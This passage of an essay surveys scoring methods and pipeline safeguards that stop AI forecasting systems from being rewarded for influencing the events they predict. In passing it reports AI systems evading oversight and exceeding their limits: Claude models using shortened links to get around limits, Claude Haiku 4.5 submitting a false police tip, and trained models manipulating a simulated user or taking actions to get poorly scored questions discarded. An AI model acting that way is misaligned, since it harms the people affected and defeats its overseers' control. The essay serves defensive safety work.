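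Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary proper score avoids this problem in general, and they offer two fixes. The first rewards the forecaster mainly for good outcomes, with a smaller reward for accuracy. Suppose the forecaster receives 1 point if the patient survives, plus half of (1 − its Brier score). An honest forecast then earns 0.8 + 0.42 = 1.22 on average, and the lie earns 0.1 + 0.455 = 0.555. The accuracy reward must be small enough that it can never outweigh the difference in outcomes between two treatments. Somebody must also put a value on every outcome, and the method explicitly gives the forecaster a stake in what happens. That may be welcome in a hospital, but a forecaster that can send email could pursue the same reward in ways nobody had approved.

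The second repair scores only the (p − q)² part of the expected Brier score, which is the error in the forecast. It leaves out the event's unpredictability, q(1 − q), the part that a forecaster improves by steering people towards predictable events. To estimate the error alone, the scorer needs n comparable cases under the same condition. If a share s of them have the outcome, the score is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1),

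where the subtraction removes the average effect of luck. At least two cases are necessary, which rules out a one-off event such as a particular election. In the hospital, this score gives the honest forecaster and the liar the same expected result, zero, because both are right about the patients they are scored on. It removes the reward for the lie without penalising it.

Boeken and colleagues compare this score with an older method from Chen and colleagues, which weights each score by one over the probability of the action taken. If the hospital withheld extra care from a random 5% of patients, the scores for those patients would count 20 times. The expected total would be 0.25 for honest forecasts and 0.81 for the lie (lower is better), so lying would no longer improve the forecaster's score. But few hospitals would agree to withhold an effective treatment to keep a forecaster honest.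 Boeken and colleagues tested these methods only on synthetic data.

### Two forecasters scored against each other

Hudson proposes joint scoring, which avoids both random treatment and payments for good outcomes. Two or more forecasters answer the same conditional questions, and each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the resulting scores always add up to zero. If two forecasters report the same probability, making the event more predictable raises both accuracy scores equally, so neither gains from it.

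The proof also needs a decision rule. For each option, the hospital believes the most favourable forecast it has received, then picks the option that looks best. Suppose both forecasters falsely report a 95% chance of death with extra care. This shared lie is unstable because either forecaster could gain by switching to the honest 20%. The hospital would then give the extra care, and the honest forecaster would outscore its rival by (0.95 − 0.2)² = 0.5625.

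A forecaster also loses by being falsely optimistic. If it claims that patients without extra care have only a 10% chance of dying, the hospital will withhold that care. Its rival can report the true 90% without changing the decision, and wins by (0.1 − 0.9)² = 0.64. In every equilibrium, where no forecaster could do better by changing only its own report, the hospital chooses the better treatment and the forecasts for that treatment are honest. Hudson also proves that among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

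Hudson tested joint scoring in a toy world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user tended to choose whichever action the forecasts made look best. The training deliberately rewarded forecasts for their effect on that choice. Without joint scoring, the model became very accurate about the chosen action, but its forecasts across all the actions improved at first and then got worse, and the user stopped benefiting from further training. With joint scoring, the forecasts for all actions and the user's results both kept improving.

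In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the user. Joint scoring with two different predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it did. This is encouraging, but the models were small networks with eight actions, which are very different from a language model forecasting a war.

The main theoretical weakness is the assumption that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows more than its rival about an option, it can expect to win by more when people choose that option. Suppose the rival is typically 20 percentage points off on one option and exactly right on the other. The better-informed forecaster then wins by 0.04 on average if people choose the first option and by nothing if they choose the second, so it benefits from steering them to the first. Using copies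 of one model with the same evidence would reduce such differences. Hudson leaves the general case to future work.

Some language-model pipelines already do part of this. When four rollouts share one outcome, each rollout's advantage under GRPO is exactly three-quarters of the score Hudson's method would give it, if the developer omits the division by the standard deviation. A full version would also need conditional questions and a decision-maker who follows the rule above.

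### When the condition never occurs

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If the hospital always gives extra care, nobody finds out whether the 90% forecast for patients without it was right. Prediction markets refund the bets when the condition isn't met, as Alexander notes. Replay training has the same problem. The archive records only what happened after the actual winner of an election won, so forecasts conditional on the other candidate winning can't be scored.

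Choosing at random works only where people can tolerate it. Hudson shows that joint scoring needs less randomness than the weighting method, because the decision-maker can randomise among acceptable options without ever having to try a terrible one. Forecasts about the excluded options may still be wrong. Another of Hudson's rules picks an option on which the forecasters disagree, which makes every lie risky. But real forecasters nearly always disagree slightly, so the choice would have little to do with which option was best.

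Games let researchers test every condition. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. These tests should show how much worse AI systems are at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, though skill at Freeciv may not carry over to politics.

A conditional forecast can also be accurate but misleading. In Alexander's example, a bad economy may help the Democrats win an election and then continue after it. The forecast "If the Democrats win, the economy will probably be bad" would be right even if their victory did the economy no harm. Boeken and colleagues rule this out by assuming that nothing influences both the condition and the outcome, which is rarely true of elections. Several companies, including Mantic and Preseen, already offer conditional forecasts,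 so how to score them is becoming a practical question.

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest a more direct method for an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions:

1. The system gives its forecast and shuts down before anybody sees it.
2. A random draw decides whether people will read the forecast.
3. If they will, the system gets a reward of zero, whatever happens.
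4. If they won't, a program waits for the outcome and scores the forecast with a proper score.

In counterfactual scoring, the system can earn a reward only when nobody sees its forecast, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is the probability of the event given that nobody sees the forecast, which gives the method its name.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody read a forecast, the company's profit stayed at its original value. When people read it, the profit became 70% of that value plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the unread forecasts but not on the ones people read.

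The main objection to the method is this remaining error. The method accurately predicts what would happen without the forecast, so its predictions are least accurate for the real world when the forecast most affects the outcome. Whether this is a drawback depends on the use. An investor would want to know that the profit will be 7.8, but a bank regulator might prefer to know how likely a run is if nobody publishes a forecast, and that question has one answer instead of three.

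The method also needs a lot of forecasts. If the draw withholds one in 100, a developer would have to make 500,000 to collect 5,000 scored outcomes. Withholding a larger share speeds up training but makes the system less useful. FutureWorld comes close to the extreme of withholding every forecast, since it apparently shows them to nobody. It lacks the random draw, which matters once people start to use the forecasts. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) explains that if the system can't tell in advance which forecasts will count for training, it can't behave well only on those.

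Withholding a system's forecast can fail to remove the reward for influence if people see other systems' forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second system the same question after withholding the first one's answer. The first system might expect people to read the second answer, and would then predict what happens after they do. Developers who use language models often run many copies on one question, so they would have to withhold all the answers together. A reader's comment on the 2019 post applies the concern to rival companies. If each company withholds its forecasts at different times, each system still learns from events that the others' published forecasts have influenced.

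### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model that has no preference about what its answers cause. The model is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of starting assumptions and a fixed body of data. No part of training may reward the model for the effects of releasing its answers. Developers also can't choose between saved versions of the model by comparing their prediction errors after release. They may record later events, but only as data for a new training run.

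Ordinary replay training already comes close to these rules, provided the developer also uses old questions to choose between versions of the model. The rest of the design is much further from current practice. Before training, software must separate verified facts from people's unverified claims, so that the model treats a claim as evidence about the speaker and the world. The paper sets out requirements for this software but doesn't give a finished algorithm. Developers would also have to train a new language model instead of starting from an existing one.

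Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal target has a property they call consequence-invariance. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely under the starting assumptions and nothing in the past favours either, swapping them must change the model's answers only by swapping the labels. In their example, a marker moves left or right at random, and publishing a forecast of "right" makes a move to the right more likely. A model with this property cannot pull the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still pull the marker towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

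A real model only approximates the ideal, so the main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous one. Here "dangerous" means that releasing the model's answers, after a safety filter, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. The theorem groups possible models by how well they fit the training target and states that

chance of a dangerous model ≤ C × R.

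R is the largest share of dangerous models in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

The proof takes a few lines once one assumes that C exists. The paper gives no way to calculate either number and argues informally that both should be small. In its example, a harmful chatbot would have to get past the filter 10,000 times, which would be extremely unlikely if the filter's errors were independent. The theorem doesn't assume independence, which would be a poor assumption for a neural network. A single learned tendency, such as underestimating the danger of a certain kind of conversation, could produce thousands of similar errors.

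The theorem also measures harm by the ideal target's own probabilities, so it does not cover dangers that cannot be seen in the data. It does not cover honest forecasts that do damage, either. For self-fulfilling forecasts, the design relies on a program around the model that searches for answers that would still be accurate after release. If there are several, the program chooses among them by written rules that people can inspect. In the bank-run example, it might publish 10% instead of 90% because a run is the worse outcome. This still influences the event, but the developer has chosen the influence openly and training has not rewarded the model for it. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments.

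### What each method would pay for an action

These methods were designed for forecasters that influence events through their answers, but a research agent can also influence events by sending a message or editing a page. The table gives an agent's expected gain from raising an event's chance from 70% to 95% and then truthfully reporting 95%, compared with taking no action and reporting 70%.

| Method | What a language-model pipeline would need | Gain from the action | Tests so far |
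|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Brier score | Nothing extra | 0.1625 | Widely used |
| Payment for good outcomes plus accuracy | A value for every outcome | At least 0.25 if success earns 1 point | None on real questions |
| Forecast error only | At least two comparable cases per condition | 0 | Synthetic data |
| Joint scoring | Several forecasters and a fixed decision rule | 0.0625 against a rival that still says 70% | Toy world |
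| Counterfactual scoring | Random withholding and automatic scoring | 0.1625 on each withheld forecast | 26 imaginary companies |
| Disinterested predictor | A new model and relabelled data | 0, because the training data are fixed | None |

Counterfactual scoring still gives an agent the full reward for an action it took while preparing a forecast, such as sending an email, because withholding the forecast does not undo the action. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this problem by assuming that the system can affect the world only through its answers. Joint scoring reduces the gain from such actions but still rewards an agent that acts without its rival's knowledge. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover agents built around their predictor.

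Scoring only the forecast error does best, but its zero reward for influence assumes that the agent already knew the chance was 70%. If the agent thought the chance was equally likely to be 60% or 80%, reporting 70% would have an expected error of 0.01, which it could avoid by making the event certain. That reward is still much smaller than the one under the Brier score. The method also needs sets of comparable cases, which are rare for questions about elections, wars and product launches.

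## Building a training pipeline in which influence does not pay

None of the new scoring methods is ready for ordinary forecasting questions, so for now a developer has to remove the reward for influence by changing the rest of the pipeline. Suppose a company working at FutureWorld's scale has a model that researches 500 questions a day on the live web. The company publishes each probability with a page of reasons, and about 322 of the 500 questions get a usable answer. Every Sunday, the company trains the model on the week's stored rollouts and keeps whichever saved version has scored best on live questions. The model also has a small trading account.

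This pipeline meets all three conditions for rewarding influence. The model can affect the outcome through readers, web tools and trades. Scoring happens after any such effects, and both training and the choice of model version can reward the result.

### Forecast again after the event

The most valuable change is for the Sunday update to train the model on new rollouts instead of reinforcing the stored ones. The company can produce these by having the model forecast the same questions again once the answers are on record. As in ordinary replay training, the new forecasts come too late to affect the outcomes, so the timing condition fails for every kind of influence.

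The difficulty is leakage. A rollout made before the event can influence the answer, and one made afterwards can copy it. The company can avoid both problems by saving the evidence before the event and letting the model search it again later:

1. On Monday, software saves a dated copy of the news and reference pages that the model is likely to want. The model makes the forecasts that customers will see.
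2. During the week, the resolver records the answers and locks them.
3. On Sunday, the model forecasts Monday's questions again, using only Monday's copy. The copy leaves out the company's own forecasts, so the model can't repeat them.
4. The company scores the new rollouts, updates the model, and uses a separate set of settled questions to choose between versions.

This keeps the training data almost as fresh, because the model still learns each week from that week's events. The company has to store the pages and pay for a second set of rollouts. FutureWorld ran all its experiments on two graphics processors, so repeating about 1,290 rollouts a day is affordable at that scale. The saved copy will also lack some of the pages that the model looks for in its new searches.

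Repeated retraining can still move a model towards self-consistent forecasts, because published forecasts may have influenced some of the recorded answers. An agent that keeps notes could also learn from live results without any training. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to keep no memory between queries, partly to rule out strategies that span several of them. AlphaBet has an optional notebook that carries beliefs from one forecast date to the next. The notebook is harmless in a closed archive, but a company with a live system should clear or inspect such notes.

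### Screen the questions and shorten the answers

None of *FutureWorld*'s question filters checks whether somebody could change the answer. One example question from its separate daily benchmark asks which of 22 listed words and phrases Google will say on its next earnings call. Coinbase's chief executive settled this kind of question by reading out a list.

The company could add a filter for questions whose outcomes a forecast could influence, which would remove the causal path for every question it caught. Boeken and colleagues define a precise test, calling a question forecast-invariant if, under a stated condition, each answer has the same probability whatever the forecast is. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a weaker test for questions with a list of possible answers, in which publishing an answer may change the probabilities but not which answer is best. Suppose share A has a 40% chance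 of being the week's best performer and share B has a 30% chance. If naming either share adds 5 percentage points to its chance, A remains the best answer and the question passes. If naming B would raise its chance to 60%, the question fails because B would become the best answer.

Screening leaves less data and removes many of the questions that customers most want answered, since people pay for forecasts to act on them. The company can reduce the loss by still publishing forecasts on those questions but leaving those questions out of training and live scores. Some questions open to influence will get through, because a language model would do the screening and nobody has a reliable set of correct classifications to check it against.

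The form of the answer also affects how much influence a forecaster has. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that a system with wide freedom over its wording may choose a phrasing that makes the answer come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth" oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. The company could similarly publish only a whole-number percentage, without reasons. Leaving out the reasons would make the forecasts harder for customers to check, but it would also remove the part most likely to persuade them.

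### Seal some of the forecasts

Sealing a forecast until its question resolves prevents it from influencing the outcome through its readers. The company must still be able to prove that it didn't write the forecast afterwards. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a way to do this for a benchmark that uses Polymarket questions. Each agent combines its forecasts with a long random number, runs them through a hash function, and posts the resulting hash on a public blockchain. Later it reveals the forecasts and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash. The system records probabilities in steps of 0.01%, so without the random number, somebody could discover a sealed forecast on a single question by trying all 10,001 possibilities.

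Foresight Arena's agents reveal their forecasts after the submission deadline, which prevents them from copying one another. But this can be well before the events are settled, so readers can still act on the forecasts. The imaginary company would have to wait until each question resolved to reveal its forecasts. It would also have to reveal every forecast it had committed to. Otherwise, it could commit to both 10% and 90% and later show only the better one.

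A sealed forecast can't help anyone decide, for example, whether to evacuate before a flood. The loss is greatest for warnings, because people who ask about future risks usually want the prediction to prove wrong, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out.

A reasonable compromise is to seal a random tenth of the forecasts, publish the rest, and use only the sealed ones for any live comparison between versions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) suggests that counterfactual scoring could solve incentive problems in many other settings, and choosing between versions is one such setting. A tenth of the company's resolved questions is about 225 a week. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, that is enough to detect a difference of about 0.025 in Brier score between two versions whose forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points. This would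 expose a badly broken version, but it could not rank two similar ones.

Sealing does not undo anything the model did while researching the question.

### Let the model read without touching the site

The next step is to prevent the model from influencing events through its tools. According to Ye and colleagues, AlphaBet's reading tool accepts only the number of an article that a search has already found. The model can't write its own web address, so it can't submit a form by putting the entries in the address.

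A closed archive is enough for training, but customers want forecasts that use the latest news. For those, the company needs a gateway, a program that fetches live pages for the model. The gateway should block the model from submitting forms, posting messages or placing orders, and should hold no passwords or payment details. It should also find where a shortened link leads before deciding whether to open it, since Claude models have used such links to get around limits. Where possible, it should give the model a recent stored copy of the page, so that the model's request never reaches the website. The model's code should run on a machine with no network connection.

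Afifi and colleagues already send web searches through a gateway, but preventing influence would also require it to check outgoing requests.

The gateway makes the model's information somewhat less current and blocks pages that require a login or a form. Xu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in limiting forecasters to vetted sources, which protects them from fabricated evidence but can make their information less timely. Search queries still leave the system, and a model may find a flaw in the gateway, deliberately or just through repeated attempts.

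### Separate the money and check the record

Removing the trading account stops the model from influencing events through market prices and from earning credit that grows with the number of shares it holds. It also limits accidents. Xu and colleagues warn that broad tool permissions can turn a forecasting error into an unnecessary order. The company can still simulate trades, as Turtel and colleagues did, to estimate what its forecasts would be worth to a trader.

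If the company wants to trade with real money, a separate team should do it with its own software. The forecaster should not see the team's positions, and trading profits should not affect its training. The team should also not trade on any question for which the company is about to publish a forecast. Otherwise it could buy shares, wait for the forecast to move the price, and sell. These rules reduce profit somewhat, and they do not stop employees from trying to influence events themselves.

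Independent resolvers protect the record of the event. Foresight Arena reads outcomes from the payout records that Polymarket uses, so the benchmark's organisers can't alter a result. But it also copies any mistake Polymarket makes, such as accepting a reading from a temperature sensor that somebody has warmed. The company should therefore check sensitive questions against two sources that collect their data separately, wait a few days for corrections, and send disagreements to a person. Discarding disputed questions instead would let a forecaster escape a bad score by corrupting one of the sources.

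The wait fits a weekly schedule and may provide more data. FutureWorld waits longer for answers in its daily benchmark than in training, and reports that this increases the share of questions it can resolve. Independent resolvers do not prevent influence on the event itself, because two honest sources will agree that a chief executive said "Web3" even if a forecast influenced the choice of words.

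### When the model acts anyway

The gateway should log every request that leaves the system. If the model submits a form, posts a comment or contacts somebody while working on an open question, the company should exclude that question from every live score. This breaks the credit condition. The exclusion has to cover all rollouts and versions, because a single action may have changed the outcome they share.

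This rule can discard a lot of data. If 2% of rollouts act on the outside world, it removes about 8% of questions when the model makes four rollouts per question, and about 28% when it makes 16. A high exclusion rate is a sign that the gateway needs fixing.

If a company still trained on live rollouts, a model that expected a bad score could also submit a pointless form to get the question discarded. To discourage this, the company could give a low fixed reward to any rollout in which the model acted, as Afifi and colleagues do when a rollout ends without a forecast. But penalising the actions that appear in the log would favour actions that the log misses, which is another reason to train on settled questions instead.

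### Publish a random half and compare

The company can also measure whether its published forecasts change events. After the model has committed to its forecasts, the company randomly selects half to publish and seals the others until their questions resolve. Since chance alone decides which forecasts people see, any systematic difference in outcomes between the halves comes from publication.

Comparing the share of questions that resolve yes when forecasts are published and when they are sealed can completely miss the effect of publication. Suppose half the forecasts are 60% and half are 40%, all are accurate when sealed, and publication makes the favoured outcome 2 percentage points more likely. With publication, 62% of the first group and 38% of the second resolve yes, so the overall share remains 50%.

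| | Yes, where the forecast was 60% | Yes, where the forecast was 40% | Yes, all questions | Favoured outcome happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Published | 62% | 38% | 50% | 62% |

Publication makes some events more likely and others less likely, so the overall share of yes answers stays at 50%. The company has to count how often outcomes went in the direction of the forecast. If this happens less often for published forecasts than for sealed ones, publication is preventing the predicted outcomes.

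Whether a forecast encourages or discourages people can depend on what they already believed. A forecast of 60%, for example, may discourage them if the market price was 80%. For questions with a market price, the company should therefore also compare outcomes when the forecast was above that price with outcomes when it was below, and choose the method before seeing any results.

The test needs a lot of questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point shift near 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

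(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 9,800 questions.

The two groups together need about 19,600 forecasts, which takes roughly 61 days at 322 a day. If the company sealed only a tenth of its forecasts, the test would take about 169 days. Related questions would lengthen it further. The draw should put related questions in the same group, because publishing one forecast about an election could affect the others.

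By comparison, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 predictions are enough to detect a 0.02 advantage in Brier score over the market. That test is much easier because it scores the forecaster and the market on the same events, so most of the luck cancels out, whereas the publication test compares different events. A company could therefore show that its model beats the market long before it knew whether the model's forecasts were changing outcomes.

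Most of FutureWorld's kinds of question, such as those about the weather, would dilute the result because forecasts can't affect their outcomes. If publishing forecasts could affect only a tenth of the questions, it would have to shift those outcomes by 20 points to produce an average shift of 2. A separate test of those questions could detect a 20-point shift with only about 98 per group, or about six days of data, provided the company had classified them correctly in advance.

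The test could still miss rare, large effects. If publication reversed one outcome in every 1,000, the average shift would be 0.1 percentage points, and detecting it would take about 67 years at the same rate. Because that one outcome might be a bank run, the company should investigate surprising, high-stakes outcomes individually, even when the average shows no shift. It also needs the gateway's logs, because the model researches both halves in the same way, so the test can't detect the effects of its tools.

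### What the published systems already have

Several of these safeguards already exist, but their builders usually adopted them for other reasons. For example, *Curating the Future*, a conference paper on the OpenForecaster work, explains that it uses an offline news collection to prevent leakage. The last two rows of the table list proposals that nobody has built.

| System | Relevant safeguards | Main reason given |
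|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket experiment | Settled training questions, fixed headlines, simulated trades | Preventing leakage; the trades estimate the forecasts' value |
| *Curating the Future* | Settled questions, offline news | Preventing leakage |
| Ye and colleagues, AlphaBet | Settled questions, dated archive, no outside actions | Keeping out later information |
| Afifi and colleagues | Settled questions, search gateway, blocked market sites | Preventing leakage and price-copying |
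| *FutureWorld* | Search as the only tool, question filters, a separate resolver for each source | Question quality and reliable answers |
| Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, Foresight Arena | Commitments, no trading, outside resolution | Independent forecasts, and results that nobody has to take on trust |
| Bengio and colleagues, disinterested predictor | Fixed training data, no selection on results after release | Preventing influence |
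| Arun, recursive forecasting | Last forecast scored against the real result | Getting useful long-range forecasts |

Of the work in the table, only Bengio and colleagues cite influence as the reason for a safeguard. Arun discusses self-fulfilling forecasts but leaves remedies for later work. FutureWorld, the only system here that trains on live outcomes, lists market prices and late answers as limitations and does not mention influence. Afifi and colleagues say their central threat is later information leaking into a rollout, a reasonable focus for questions that have already resolved.

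A safeguard works regardless of why a builder adopted it, but the builder may drop it once that reason no longer applies. For example, a builder who uses an archive only to prevent leakage has no reason to keep it when moving to live questions, where leakage largely disappears and influence becomes possible.

### Is it too early for this?

The case for waiting to add these safeguards is fairly strong. FutureWorld's models are small and can only search. Nobody has documented an AI forecaster changing an outcome to improve its score, and most forecasts have too few readers to affect the outcome. Sealing forecasts also annoys customers, and a slower gateway can make a forecaster lose a tournament.

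But a model can accidentally influence events through tools even if it is bad at forecasting and has no goal of influencing anything. Claude Haiku 4.5, which submitted the false police tip, is a small model. Forecasting models have also become more accurate. In March 2026, Thinking Machines published Mantic's assessment that the top systems were approaching superforecasters' accuracy on geopolitics and current affairs, and the best have since roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. As accuracy improves, more people will have reason to act on the forecasts.

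Some safeguards are also much harder to add later. A company can't go back and save the pages its model would have seen last year, or randomly withhold forecasts it has already published. Sealing a tenth of the forecasts is easy before customers have contracts for all of them. A developer who adds a gateway after months of live training may have a model that has already learned to act to influence events.

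It makes sense to adopt the measures at different times. Read-only tools, logs, a separate trading account and training on settled questions are easy to adopt, and several research teams already use some of them to prevent leakage. A company should have them in place before it connects live results to training. It can use duplicate resolvers only for questions whose records are easy to change, and wait to seal half its forecasts until it has enough readers for the test to be informative. Xu and colleagues recommend that deployed forecasters keep auditable records of their tool actions and monitor how their forecasts feed back into events. Both are worth starting while the expected effect is close to zero, because the early records give a baseline for detecting change.
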